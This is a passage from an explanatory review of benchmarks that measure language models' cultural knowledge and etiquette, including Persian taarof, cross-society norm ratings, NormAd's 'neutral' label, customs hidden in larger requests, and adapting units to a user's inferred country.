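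The system's Ethiopian score was the same in Amharic and English. That would be a strange coincidence if it were relying on general knowledge of Ethiopia, but would be expected if it had access to the published answers. It could have encountered them in training or in the documents it retrieved before answering. Another team's system, which used several models, scored 50.6% on the same Amharic questions. GPT-4.1's score of 35.4% gives no sign of a large leak in its case.

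The new data solves the problem only temporarily. Most of its questions are translations of the old ones, although the answers for the added places are new. The organizers have since put those answers online too, so a high score from a future model will raise the same doubt.

Strict matching, on the other hand, lowers scores, especially in languages such as Persian and Arabic, where one word can take many forms. In the contest's check on Persian, human raters scored one system 18 points higher than the program did. The program gave that team's system 64.0% on Iran in Persian and 75.8% on the US in English, a gap of about 12 points. Human raters might also have accepted more of the English answers, so the gap would not necessarily reverse. But a gap of that size between English and Persian is not good evidence of a difference in knowledge until people have checked the answers in both languages.

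Even a perfect scoring program would give no point to many good answers, because five people cannot list everything that is normal in a country. This matters more where residents agree less. In the original BLEnD data, the most popular answer got an average of 3.5 votes out of five in South Korea and 2.8 in Northern Nigeria. GPT-4.1 scored 59.5%, but it may have given good answers to some of the other 40% of questions. Without a human score on the same questions, it is hard to know how far below a local person it was.

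### More than a hundred languages

*Global PIQA* covers far more languages than BLEnD and, unlike BLEnD, has a human score for some of them. Its first version, from October 2025, has 100 questions in each of 116 language varieties. Each question has two options, and the writers tried to make the wrong one as similar as possible to the right one. Some writers first had language models draft questions, with poor results. Two groups kept count and found 15% and 22% of their drafts good enough to keep.

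Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with an average of 91.7%. It scored 80.2% in Sub-Saharan Africa and between 90% and 97% in the other nine world regions. Other leading models had a larger gap between regions. GPT-5 scored 94.7% on Western European languages and 70.4% on Sub-Saharan African ones, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94.6% and 74.7%.

With two options per question, a model that guessed every time would still get about half right, so the scores understate the difference. A model would score 80.2% if it could answer about 60% of the questions and guessed the rest. For Western Europe, where Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 95.6%, that share is about 91%. On that simple assumption, a 15-point gap in scores corresponds to a gap of about 31 points in the share of questions the model can answer without guessing.

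Regional averages also hide very low scores in some languages, and the gap between languages reached 37 points. In seven of these languages, no model reached 80%. The best scores were 60% in Ekpeye, 63% in Manipuri, 64% in Urhobo, 66% in Burushaski, 68% in Lingala, 71% in Idoma and 74% in Chakavian. These scores are too imprecise to rank the languages exactly, because a score of 60% on 100 questions has a margin of error of about ten points either way.

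These scores depend on both language ability and cultural knowledge, as does BLEnD's 12%. A model might contain much more information about daily life in the communities that speak Ekpeye, Urhobo and Idoma, all languages of Nigeria, than it can use in those languages. The October 2025 version had no translated questions to help separate the two.

People averaged 95.1% in informal tests on 12 languages. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored close to that average in Western European languages and well below it in Sub-Saharan African ones. The comparison is rough because the human tests were informal and covered only about a tenth of the languages. Still, the high human average makes it less likely that bad questions are the main reason for the low scores.

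Human scores are especially important for CulturalBench (Chiu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), another benchmark of cultural knowledge. Its questions come from red-teaming, in which people deliberately look for questions that a model gets wrong. If residents can answer these questions easily, a model's failures on them point to gaps in its knowledge. But a model will fail more often on questions chosen this way than on those people normally ask.

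### Whether the gap is closing

Scores have risen, and the gap has narrowed in parts of Asia. There is much less evidence of this for Sub-Saharan Africa.

The most recent results are average scores, which are of limited use because they don't show which languages improved. timkellogg.me's *Bluesky Thread* (2025) reproduces results in which Gemini 3 Pro scores 93.4% on *Global PIQA*, up from 91.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro still led llm-stats.com's leaderboard for the benchmark in May 2026, ahead of Gemini 3 Flash with 92.8% and Qwen3.6 Plus with 89.8%. An average over more than 100 languages can rise by two points because the weakest languages improved a lot or because most of the others improved a little.

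Comparing older and newer versions of the same downloadable model is more informative, because *Global PIQA* gives their scores by region. From Gemma 2 27B to Gemma 3 27B, both made by Google, the score rose by 1 point on Western European languages, 6 on South Asian ones and 10 on Central Asian ones. From Qwen 2.5 32B to Qwen 3 32B, the score rose by 11 points on Central Asian languages and fell by 2 on both Western European and Sub-Saharan African ones. Gemma's score on Sub-Saharan African languages rose by 25 points, but this exaggerates the progress. The older model scored 42%, which is worse than guessing, so it probably often failed to give a usable answer.

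On the original BLEnD questions, GPT-4.1 seems to have improved on GPT-4 more in language than in local knowledge. GPT-4's score for Ethiopia in Amharic was 57 points below its score for the US, and GPT-4.1's was 45 points below. In English, the gap was 37 points for GPT-4 and 38 for GPT-4.1. The comparison is shaky because the 2024 and 2026 tests used different prompts and scoring. In Myung and colleagues' test, a long response could earn the point by containing a listed answer, while Ousidhoum and colleagues required the response to match one. The Hausa score fell from 45.9% to 32.4% between the two tests, more likely because the scoring changed than because the newer model knew less about Northern Nigeria.

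There is even less published evidence on what the newest models know about daily life. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) reports 92.6% on MMMLU, a translated test of mostly academic subjects, but no score for everyday knowledge. The results table that Google DeepMind published for Gemini 4 in November 2026 covers coding, office work, science and security, but includes no multilingual test. Gemini 4 may well know more about life in Kinshasa or Addis Ababa than its predecessors, but users there can't tell from the table.

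Whether a gap is closing can also depend on whether one compares scores or mistakes. In the October 2025 results, Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, scored 72.4% on Western European languages and 57.5% on Sub-Saharan African ones, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 95.6% and 80.2%. The gap is about 15 points for both models. But Qwen made about one and a half times as many mistakes in the African languages as in the European ones, and Gemini made four and a half times as many. Speakers of the African languages get far better answers from Gemini than from Qwen, but Gemini's mistakes are more concentrated in their languages.

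## How well models judge greetings, offers and manners

Most questions in BLEnD are about what people do, such as what children eat as a snack. Manners also involve norms. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues, 2025) defines norms as informal, widely shared rules that people uphold by approving and disapproving of each other's behaviour. In a town where hosts serve visitors tea, for example, there may be a norm that visitors should refuse the first cup. Someone who wants to follow this norm also needs to know where it applies (perhaps at a neighbour's house but not in a café) and how much it matters if they break it.

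The situation matters more for some norms than for others. Eriksson and colleagues asked people what was wrong with various behaviours in various places. The behaviour alone explained 91% of the variation in whether people called something vulgar, but only 21% of the variation in whether they said it made no sense, which depended mostly on the place. Norms also differ in strictness. *CultureForest* (2026), a benchmark covering 53 countries and regions, contrasts the strict ban on pork in Muslim communities with the use of chopsticks in China, where a fork is fine in a steakhouse.

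### Taarof, the Persian custom of offering and refusing

Taarof is a Persian system of ritual politeness in which people often say something other than what they mean. They repeat offers after a refusal, turn down gifts they will later accept, and play down compliments. *We Politely Insist* (Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a taxi ride in Iran.

At the end of a taxi ride in Iran, the driver may say, "Be my guest this time." A foreigner might take this literally as the offer of a free ride, thank him and get out. An Iranian passenger would usually recognize the offer as a courtesy and insist on paying. The driver may refuse again, and the passenger insists again, before he takes the money. The driver has then shown generosity without losing his fare, and the passenger has shown that they did not want to take advantage of him. A passenger who accepts the first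 offer puts the driver in an awkward position, since he can hardly ask for the fare after waiving it.

A model that refuses every offer will sometimes get taarof wrong. An employee should at first decline when a boss who is getting up to pour coffee offers some. But if an employee brings a traditional drink from her own culture to a meeting, the chief executive should accept it, because refusing could seem disrespectful. The right answer can also change during a conversation. In one scenario, a guest who is full has already declined chocolate a couple of times, and the host says he won't take no for an answer. The guest should now accept a piece, even without intending to eat it. One non-Iranian participant in the study said "Excuse me? I said no!" instead of accepting.

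### How models did on the taarof benchmark

Gohari Sadr and colleagues built a benchmark of 450 role-play scenarios on 12 topics, including payment, invitations and compliments. They took the norms from academic and cultural references, used GPT-4 to write variations on their own scenarios, and had five native speakers review the results. Each scenario gives the place, the two people's roles, some background and an opening line, and the model writes the reply. Taarof is appropriate in 70% of the scenarios, and a direct reply is appropriate in the rest. GPT-4 judged whether each reply followed the expected etiquette, and its judgments matched human ones for 94% of a sample of 50 replies.

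The team tested five models from 2024: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek V3, the small Llama 3 8B, and Dorna, a Llama model further trained on Persian text. In English, with Iran named as the setting, the models replied appropriately in 34–42% of the scenarios that called for taarof and 76–93% of those that did not. On a sample of the taarof scenarios, native Persian speakers scored 81.8%, heritage speakers 60.0%, and non-Iranians 42.3%, which is about as well as the models did on taarof. Each group had only 11 people, so these figures are approximate, but even native speakers seem to depart from the expected reply almost one time in five.

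The models' replies were usually polite by non-Persian standards. An automatic politeness classifier rated 84% of Llama 3's replies as polite or somewhat polite, but only 42% met Persian expectations. For example, when a colleague offered to share his lunch, Llama 3 thanked him and accepted immediately. Some replies followed Persian etiquette but for the wrong reason. GPT-4o insisted on paying a restaurant bill because the man customarily pays, although nobody had told it that it was playing a man.

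When the prompts were in Persian instead of English, DeepSeek V3's score on the taarof scenarios rose from 36.6% to 68.6%, GPT-4o's rose by 33 points and Llama 3's by 13. The larger models had therefore learned more about taarof than their English replies suggested, perhaps because written Persian dialogue is full of such exchanges. Naming Iran in the English prompts made little difference to the three larger models. Some of the low English scores may come from models that have learned the custom but fail to recognize that it applies (see the next section).

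Further training also worked well. The team used 345 scenarios to prepare training examples for Llama 3 8B and kept 105 for testing. On the test scenarios that called for taarof, the original model scored 37.2%. It scored 57.6% with 12 worked examples in the prompt, 59.0% after training on examples of replies, and 79.5% after training on pairs of good and bad replies (Direct Preference Optimization). The last score was close to the native speakers' score. This version's score on scenarios calling for a direct reply also rose, from 63.0% to 70.4%, so it had not simply learned to refuse everything.

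The scores may overstate how much the trained model learned about Persian manners in general. The test scenarios came from the same collection of norms as the training scenarios, and GPT-4 both wrote some of the training replies and judged the results. The model also gave only one reply per scenario, so the test could not show whether it would stop insisting at the right time. Users also don't always need good etiquette. In one scenario, a boss suggests sushi to an employee who is allergic to seafood. A trained model replied that it would pick a restaurant that avoided seafood. GPT-4 marked this wrong because an employee should hold back such needs at first, though many people with an allergy would prefer that reply.

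### Comparing models with a survey of 90 societies

Taarof is one custom in one culture. To test whether models know how manners vary around the world, researchers need ratings of the same behaviour from many societies, which the Global Study of Everyday Norms provides. In 2023 and 2024, 25,422 people in 90 societies rated 15 behaviours, such as eating, arguing and flirting, in 10 situations, such as on a bus or at a funeral. Each person rated some of the 150 combinations on a six-point scale from −2.5 (extremely inappropriate) to 2.5 (extremely appropriate).

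In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) compared these ratings with estimates from GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They gave each model a society and a scenario and asked it to estimate the average rating people there would give. They asked each question five times and averaged the answers.

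They then measured the size of the differences between societies separately from their pattern. Suppose that four societies rate eating on a bus, and three invented models estimate the ratings:

| | Society A | Society B | Society C | Society D | Spread relative to survey | Correlation with survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | −1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | | |
| Model 1 | −0.75 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 50% | 1.0 |
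| Model 2 | 0.5 | −1.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 100% | 0.0 |
| Model 3 | −0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 50% | 0.2 |

Model 1 ranks the societies in the right order but estimates the differences between them at half their actual size. This is compression, a tendency to underestimate the differences that surveys measure between societies. Model 2 gets the size of the differences right but does not identify which societies are stricter. Model 3 gets both the order and the size of the differences wrong. It correctly rates A as the strictest society, but it rates B, the second strictest, as the most permissive.

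The real models were most like Model 3. The table below gives their averages over the 150 scenarios. It also shows how well they ranked the scenarios within a society, and the share of respondents whose ratings were further from their society's average than the model's estimates.

| Model | Spread relative to survey | Correlation across societies | Correlation across scenarios within a society | Respondents less accurate than the model |
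|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 49% | .27 | .86 | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 | 43% | .24 | .83 | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47% | .23 | .83 | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47% | .33 | .87 | 58% |

Correcting for the limited number of respondents changed little, with a spread of 47–54% and correlations of .26 to .40.

The high correlations within societies mean that the models are good at distinguishing generally acceptable behaviour from unacceptable behaviour. That is enough for many questions, because people in different societies rank the 150 scenarios similarly. Eriksson and colleagues, who published the survey in 2025, described the differences between societies as relatively small. A model is therefore unlikely to recommend kissing in a job interview anywhere. Models are much less reliable where societies disagree, and those are the points a traveller or new arrival is most likely to ask about.

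Someone who knows little about how societies differ does best to guess near the average for all of them, so compression is not necessarily a mistake. In the invented example, a model that gave every society a rating of 0 would be off by one point on average, the same as Model 3. Exaggerating the differences would help only if the model got their direction right, so the weak correlation is the more serious problem. Eriksson and colleagues could not tell whether the models lacked the information or failed to express it in numbers. The models were not simply avoiding extreme ratings, since within each society their ratings were more spread out than the respondents' were.

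The survey's samples were not nationally representative. The average respondent was 28, and on average 70% of a society's respondents were students. An unusual sample could make a society look stricter or more permissive than it is, and so lower the correlations. However, the respondents' answers on belief in God, gender equality and personal freedom correlated fairly well (.73 to .85) with those from representative surveys. Asking GPT-5 specifically about university students raised its correlation with the students' ratings only from .28 to .30.

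The models did no better at estimating how norms had changed. Eriksson and colleagues asked the models for ratings for today and for twenty years ago, and compared the difference with an earlier survey of 26 of the same societies. Always guessing that people had become more permissive would have been right about the direction of change in 56% of the scenarios. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right in 65%, but the other three models were right in only 46–52%.

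### Kissing, flirting and more ordinary behaviour

The models did much better on some behaviours than on others. GPT-5's estimates had an average correlation with the survey of .62 for kissing and .58 for flirting, compared with .12 for using a mobile phone, .11 for reading a newspaper and .07 for talking. The behaviours ranked in nearly the same order for the other models. The models were generally better at telling societies apart on behaviours that respondents were more likely to describe as vulgar. Eriksson and colleagues first found this pattern in GPT-5, then registered a prediction that it would hold for the three other models and confirmed it.

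They suggest that people write more openly about cultural differences involving vulgarity, so models are trained on more text about them. This would fit the reporting bias described in the first section. The writer of a travel guide is likely to warn readers about kissing in public but has little reason to mention how people feel about newspapers in restaurants. The explanation is tentative because it is based on only 15 behaviours.

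### Whether models know richer societies better

At first sight, the models also seem to judge richer societies more accurately. Eriksson and colleagues compared the size of each model's errors with the Human Development Index, a United Nations measure that combines income, education and life expectancy. After the team removed any general tendency to rate a society too strictly or too leniently, errors were smaller for more developed societies, with correlations of −.52 to −.77.

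Most of the link between a society's development and how closely the models matched its survey ratings disappeared after adjusting for how unusual the society's norms were and how far apart its average ratings of different scenarios were. The models gave widely spread ratings for every society, so they came closer to the survey where respondents' ratings were also widely spread, which was more common in developed societies. After the adjustment, a small link with development remained for GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but there was no clear link for the other two models.

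Development may still matter, because spread and development are closely related (a correlation of .71) and hard to separate. Careless answers could also be part of the explanation. They tend to pull a society's averages towards each other, and the share of respondents who passed an attention check varied greatly between societies.

Another comparison gives even less support to the idea that models know Western manners best. Eriksson and colleagues measured how much of each society's difference from the worldwide average the models captured. All four captured more for Asia (26–44%) than for the West (18–29%), which included all of Europe. The range for Africa was 18–33%. The previous section described how models do better on factual questions about rich countries, but that advantage may not extend to what is distinctive about those countries' manners.

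### Asking in the local language

Most people in the survey answered in a local language, while the models' main prompts were in English. Eriksson and colleagues repeated the questions in the language of the survey for 16 societies and 30 scenarios. The correlations rose by .04 to .12, and the differences between societies in the models' answers grew but stayed smaller than in the survey. Claude Opus 4.6 changed the most, with its spread rising from 41% to 82% of the survey's.

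A larger spread in answers did not always mean better knowledge. When the team asked about Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey in each country's language, the extra differences matched the survey more closely for two models but not for the other two. The comparison between Algeria and Saudi Arabia was an especially clear test because respondents in both countries had used the same Arabic questionnaire. No model reproduced the difference between the two countries' norms when asked in either English or Arabic.

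These gains are small compared with the effect of Persian on the taarof scores, perhaps because the tasks are quite different. A model replying to a taxi driver in Persian can draw on phrases that Persian speakers use in that situation, but there is probably little text in any language that gives an average rating for singing on a bus. Writing in the local language may therefore help a model more with choosing what to say than with judging how people will react.

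### When the prompt names no society

Eriksson and colleagues also asked the models to rate the 150 scenarios without naming a society. These ratings show a model's default, the place or practice it assumes when the user names none. For three of the four models, they were closest to the model's ratings for the United States. For Claude Opus 4.6, they were slightly closer to its ratings for Australia, with the United States second. Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom were also among the closest matches.

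The default matched Americans' actual answers less closely. When all 90 societies were ranked by how closely their survey ratings matched each model's default, the United States came between 4th and 24th. So someone who asks whether it is rude to eat on a bus, without saying where, will probably get an answer that fits the model's picture of the United States, and even an American user can't be sure that picture is accurate.

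### NormAd and the problem with "neutral"

*NormAd* (Rao, Yerukola and colleagues, 2024), an influential earlier benchmark, seemed to show that models could hardly judge manners when given only the country. It consists of about 2,600 short stories that GPT-4 wrote, based on etiquette from 75 countries. In one story, a dinner guest empties his plate to show that he enjoyed the meal, although Egyptian etiquette calls for leaving a little food. Models had to classify the behaviour as acceptable, unacceptable or neither, given either the specific rule, the country and a general value such as appreciation for the host's effort, or only the country.

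When given the relevant rule, GPT-4 chose the right answer 87.6% of the time, though it had an advantage because it wrote the stories. Two graduate students scored 95.6%. When given only the country, the best models of the time scored 51–56%. They did worst on gifts, where norms can specify the number, colour and presentation. Rao and colleagues concluded that models struggled to adapt to different cultures.

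In November 2026, Singh, Pathak and colleagues argued in *When "Neutral" Means Irrelevant* that much of the drop came from how the benchmark defined "neither", which it labelled "neutral". To create a neutral item, Rao and colleagues had paired a story with an unrelated rule from another part of the world. In one example, a guest arrives early, greets her host warmly and thanks her before leaving, while the rule is about dressing neatly. A model shown the rule can tell that it doesn't apply, but a model shown only the word "Peru" can't know that the question was meant to be about clothes. It may reasonably answer that the guest behaved well, or that she should not have come early, and either answer counts as wrong.

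The label therefore merges the question of whether a norm applies with the question of whether the person followed it. Neutral items make up 30% of the current version of the benchmark, so a model that never answered "neither" but judged every other story correctly would score about 70%. Given only the country, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 65.3%, getting none of the neutral items right but about 94% of the others.

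Singh and colleagues then asked separately whether a norm applied and whether the person had followed it, testing five small downloadable models as well as Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna. They scored the answers from 0 for chance to 1 for perfect. When the prompt gave only the country instead of the rule, the models' average score fell from 0.63 to 0.05 on whether a norm applied, and from 0.88 to 0.53 on whether the person had followed it. Explaining in the prompt what "neither" meant helped when the rule was included but did little when it was left out. It also made the models answer "neither" to more of the ordinary stories.

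The original finding therefore holds, but in a weaker form. Most models get worse at spotting bad manners when they are given only the name of a country and not the rule of etiquette, but how much worse varies greatly. GPT-5.6 Luna accepted 3% of the breaches of etiquette when given the rule and 40% when given only the country, while Gemini 3.8 Flash accepted 2% and 8%. Five of the seven models were more likely to accept a breach than to object to acceptable behaviour. Gifts also remained the hardest topic. GPT-5.6 Luna accepted the gift in 19 of 22 stories about unsuitable gifts in Latin America, and Gemini 3.8 Flash accepted it in one. Nobody has measured how many such breaches local people would miss if they were also given only the story and the country.

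The claim that models do best on English-speaking countries now has less support. Rao and colleagues found that the best models of 2024 scored clearly higher on English-speaking countries than on African and Islamic ones. In the 2026 tests that named only the country, average scores were 58% for East Asian countries, 55% for English-speaking ones, 50% for African and Islamic ones and 49% for Latin America. These are still three-way scores that include the neutral items, so they are poor evidence for any ranking of regions.

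*CultureForest* uses the same collection of etiquette as NormAd, but it covers newer models and avoids the neutral label in its two simpler tests. GPT-5.2 picked the one fully appropriate action out of four 92% of the time. When it had to judge each action separately, it got all four right on only 53% of the questions. That drop is less severe than it looks, because a model that judged each action correctly 85% of the time would get all four right only about half the time. The gap between GPT-5.2's best and worst countries also grew, from 15 points to 46. Chance accounts for some of that gap, since there are only around 100 questions per country, but the multiple-choice scores clearly miss many errors in judging what is acceptable.

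## Whether models use what they know in ordinary requests

Most of the tests described so far are openly about a custom. Someone planning a lunch or a trip usually doesn't mention the relevant custom, often because they have never heard of it. To help them, a model has to point out, without being asked, that one detail of the request will cause trouble in that place.

### Knowing, noticing and acting

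Cultural competence involves knowing a practice, noticing that it is relevant to a request, and acting on it. *XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that suggests thanking someone in France with chrysanthemums, which people there associate with death. Suppose someone who has just moved to Lyon asks a chatbot to plan a thank-you lunch for a neighbour on a budget of €80. The message lists the dishes, the guests' allergies and the nearest shops, and mentions a bunch of chrysanthemums for the neighbour.

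A model that doesn't know what chrysanthemums mean in France will leave them in the plan, and will approve of them if the user asks directly. A model that does know may still fail to apply that knowledge to the request. It adds up the cost of the meal, reminds the user to collect the chrysanthemums at eleven, and explains the problem only if someone asks. Another model might mention the problem and then put chrysanthemums on the shopping list anyway. The right response also depends on the people involved. If the neighbour has said chrysanthemums are her favourite flowers, the plan can stay as it is.

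A model that lacks a fact about a custom needs better training text or a way to look the fact up, while a model that has the fact but doesn't use it may only need different instructions. A model that has the knowledge should do well when someone asks about the custom directly, and should improve with an instruction that adds no facts, while a model that lacks it should do neither. The taarof results in the previous section suggest that some knowledge goes unused, since the larger models followed the custom much more often in Persian than in English.

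### Customs hidden in larger requests

The cultural half of XL-SafetyBench, from May 2026, tests whether models notice culturally important details inside requests about something else, which Choi and colleagues call embedded sensitivities. It covers the United States, France, Germany, Spain, South Korea, Japan, India, Indonesia, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates, each in one language. Each country has 20 customs or rules on gifts and symbols, food, mourning, public behaviour, hierarchy, and laws that people might break by accident. A language model with web search was told to favour customs and rules that only locals and long-term residents would know. It proposed candidates, and two native speakers per country then ranked them.

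Each custom appears in a direct and an embedded form. In Türkiye, for example, people consider it disrespectful to throw bread away. The direct form is a one- or two-sentence message from someone who is about to break the custom without realizing it. An embedded form might be a long request for help clearing up after a party, with one line about putting the leftover bread in the bin. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the embedded scenarios, with instructions to give the user a demanding main task, such as a budget or an itinerary, and never to draw attention to the custom. Gemini 3 Flash rejected scenarios where the problem was too obvious or seemed forced. The native speakers then picked five scenarios per custom, or 100 per country.

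GPT-5.2 judged whether each response engaged with the scenario and whether it explicitly recognized the hidden problem. A model's score is the share of its engaged responses that recognized the problem. Native speakers agreed with GPT-5.2 on 87.6% of a sample of 350 responses. The score is a better measure of whether a model notices the problem than of whether it acts on it. A model that warns about chrysanthemums but leaves them on the shopping list could still get credit, while one that suggests roses without giving a reason might not.

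Across ten widely used models, average recognition fell from 83.2% on the direct questions to 49.9% on the embedded scenarios.

| Model | Asked directly | Embedded in a larger request |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.5% | 76.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.9% | 72.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 90.4% | 68.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.9% | 64.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93.0% | 63.6% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 87.9% | 60.4% |
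| GPT-5 mini | 82.3% | 42.8% |
| Grok 4.20 | 83.9% | 25.4% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 69.8% | 13.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 58.8% | 11.5% |

Missing knowledge can explain only part of these failures. The average model failed to recognize 17% of the customs when asked directly. Even if it missed all five scenarios about each of those customs, those scenarios would make up only about a third of the 50% of scenarios it missed. The same calculation gives a share of at most 19% for Gemini 3 Flash and 47% for Llama 4 Maverick. So for every model, more than half of the missed scenarios involved a custom it had recognized when asked directly.

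GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20 did about equally well on the direct questions, but GPT-5.4 noticed the embedded problem two and a half times as often. A benchmark with only direct questions would not have shown this difference.

However, the direct questions may overstate what models know. A short message about one planned action suggests that something is wrong with it, so a model with only a vague idea of the custom may advise caution as a guess. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the two forms also differ in length and framing, so the drop has no single cause. Some models may also connect the detail with the custom but answer only the question the user asked.

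The 49.9% average also doesn't measure how often chatbots overlook customs in everyday use, because Choi and colleagues deliberately kept scenarios that a model without local knowledge would probably get wrong. Every scenario contains a problem, so the test doesn't penalize false alarms. A model that added a cultural warning to every reply could score well but be tiresome to use. The taarof benchmark included scenarios in which the custom did not apply, to guard against a similar weakness.

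### Countries, topics and local models

The average score on the embedded scenarios was 69.5% for the United States, 59.8% for South Korea, 46.1% for France, 38.5% for Türkiye and 37.7% for India. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model overall, detected 90% of the American problems but only 63% of the Indian ones.

The language of the prompt seems to explain little of this. When Choi and colleagues tried English prompts for seven of the countries, average scores rose by 1 to 4 points in India, Japan, South Korea and Türkiye, and fell by 1 to 6 points in France, Germany and Spain. BLEnD found a much larger effect for Amharic in 2024, but Amharic has far less text online than any of these languages. General ability in the language doesn't explain the ranking either. The models scored slightly lower in Korean than in Hindi on a translated academic test, yet detected far more of the Korean problems.

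Differences in the test could explain some of the gap between countries. The scenarios for each country involve only 20 customs, which different people selected, and some sets may be harder than others. India is also a difficult case because customs there vary so much by region and religion.

The models did worst on gifts and symbols, such as unlucky numbers and colours, averaging 31.5%, and best on laws, at 56.3%. This may be because models learn more from published laws than from customs that people rarely write down. But a model may also be more likely to interrupt a request to warn about a fine than about an unlucky colour.

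Local models, which developers build or adapt for one country or language, scored poorly on scenarios from their own countries. Choi and colleagues tested 27 of them, three for each country except the United States. Only two scored above 15%, and eight scored zero. The best, EXAONE 236B from the Korean company LG, scored 30.0%, about half the average of the ten global models on the same Korean scenarios.

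Many of the local models are small. The twelve with fewer than 10 billion parameters averaged 1.1%, and the eight with more than 50 billion averaged 13.8%. Some of the smallest could hardly do the task. CroissantLLM, a French model with 1.3 billion parameters, engaged with only a quarter of the scenarios. But size and general ability don't fully explain the low scores. A.X-K1, a Korean model with 519 billion parameters, scored 82.4% on the academic test in Korean, close to GPT-5.4's 84.6%. On the Korean cultural scenarios, it scored 7.0%, compared with 75.0% for GPT-5.4.

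Choi and colleagues compared direct and embedded forms only for the ten global models, so it is unclear whether the local models lack the knowledge or fail to use it. A.X-K1 might recognize most of the Korean customs if asked about them directly. Either way, training on a country's language was not enough to make these models recognize its customs in ordinary requests.

### Hints about where the user lives

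A model sometimes has to work out which country's practices apply, because users often reveal where they live without saying so. Miao, Zhu and Shwartz tested this in *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (June 2026), using CAPRI, a collection of English conversations with graded hints about the user's country. Each conversation comes with a picture and ends with a question about it, such as the temperature on a thermometer or the price of a chair. The model should answer in the unit the user is used to, such as Fahrenheit for an American or Celsius for a French person. Only the unit is scored, so a model that misreads the thermometer can still be marked correct.

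Units make a good test because most countries have a clear standard, whereas people can disagree about manners. Miao and colleagues covered temperature, distance, speed, room size and price in ten countries. They left out distance and room size for the United Kingdom because people there mix metric and imperial units.

Each conversation has several versions. In the least informative version, the user asks only the final question. In others, the user also gives one or two hints, such as the name Antoine, a phone number in the French format or a purchase from the French retailer Fnac. In the most explicit version, the user says "I am from France". The researchers asked models to name the user's country and, in a separate test, to answer the user's question. They tested Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a fast and inexpensive model, and downloadable models from the Qwen3-VL, Gemma 4 and Llama 3.2 families.

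With one hint, the best model in each family named the right country about 80% of the time, and with two hints it was almost always right. Accuracy in choosing units started at 30–60%, improved much more slowly, and still lagged behind accuracy in naming the country when the models had both hints. This happened even though the prompt included an instruction to suit the answer to the user's cultural background, but it did not include an instruction to work out that background first.

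When Miao and colleagues added an instruction to infer the user's background before answering, the models chose the right unit about as often as they named the right country, or more often. Letting the models reason without this instruction also helped, but less. The improvement from the instruction is the clearest evidence in these experiments that models have knowledge they don't use. The instruction contained no new facts about France or Celsius, so the models must already have known enough to choose the right unit.

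The instruction worked less well for small models. Miao and colleagues searched the models' written reasoning for an explicit link between the user's country and the answer. They found one in 97% of cases for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, 71% for the 8-billion one and only 3% for the smallest Gemma model. The search relied on connecting words such as "so" and missed some links that were phrased differently. Llama 3.2 seems to have had a different problem. It often chose the wrong unit even when the user had named their country, so it may not have learned which units each country uses.

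Given no hints, the models declined to name a country in many responses. When they did name one, it was most often the United States. The larger Qwen model guessed it 94% of the time. Yet the models mostly answered in metric units, which Americans don't use for everyday measurements, so a model's choice of unit can be largely independent of its guess about the user's country. Metric units are still a sensible default for an unknown user, since most of the world uses them.

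Prices were an exception, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave every price in dollars when it had no hints. This may be because dollars appear more often in training text. In a search of a large collection of web text, Miao and colleagues found the abbreviation "USD" about twice as often as the other currencies in their test combined.

Because most of the ten countries use metric units, a system that ignored the user and always answered in metric units and dollars would get about 74% of the units right. A fairly high overall score can therefore hide a failure to adapt. Conversations about prices and conversations with American users are the hardest to get right without adapting. The models did worse without hints than that system would have.

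People don't always adapt either. Miao and colleagues asked people who had lived in the relevant countries to play the chatbot. These participants used the right unit 91% of the time in the main conversations, nearly all of which involved users from a country they knew well, but only 75% of the time when an American user appeared among them. These figures exclude participants who misunderstood or ignored the task.

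A model may change its answer after a hint without adapting to the user's country. In another test, the models chose words such as "afternoon", "evening" or "night" for pictures of clocks. There was no right answer, since people use these words differently. For Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the first hint changed "evening" to "night" at the same time of day for nine of the ten countries. If the hint had made the model adapt to local usage, the changes should have varied more between countries.

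The gap may be smaller when people write in their own language. In a small trial with 63 conversations about prices, translated into French, Korean and Portuguese, the larger Qwen model could easily name the country from the language alone. It still gave prices in dollars in 29% of the conversations without hints and 5% of those with two hints. Language doesn't always identify the country, though, since a Portuguese speaker might live in Brazil or Portugal.

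CAPRI treats adapting to the inferred country as correct. The fairness section discusses whether a model should adapt to a guessed background at all, and the safety section covers health conversations that only hint at the norms involved.

### Translations and regional dishes

A model can also fail to use what it knows when translating. In *Culture-Aware Machine Translation in Large Language Models*, Yuan, Ye and colleagues (2026) collected sentences from novels in Chinese, English, Japanese, Russian and Spanish, along with professional translations. Each sentence mentions something culturally specific. A careless translator might turn a pipa (a Chinese lute) into a banjo, or ten li (about five kilometres) into ten miles.

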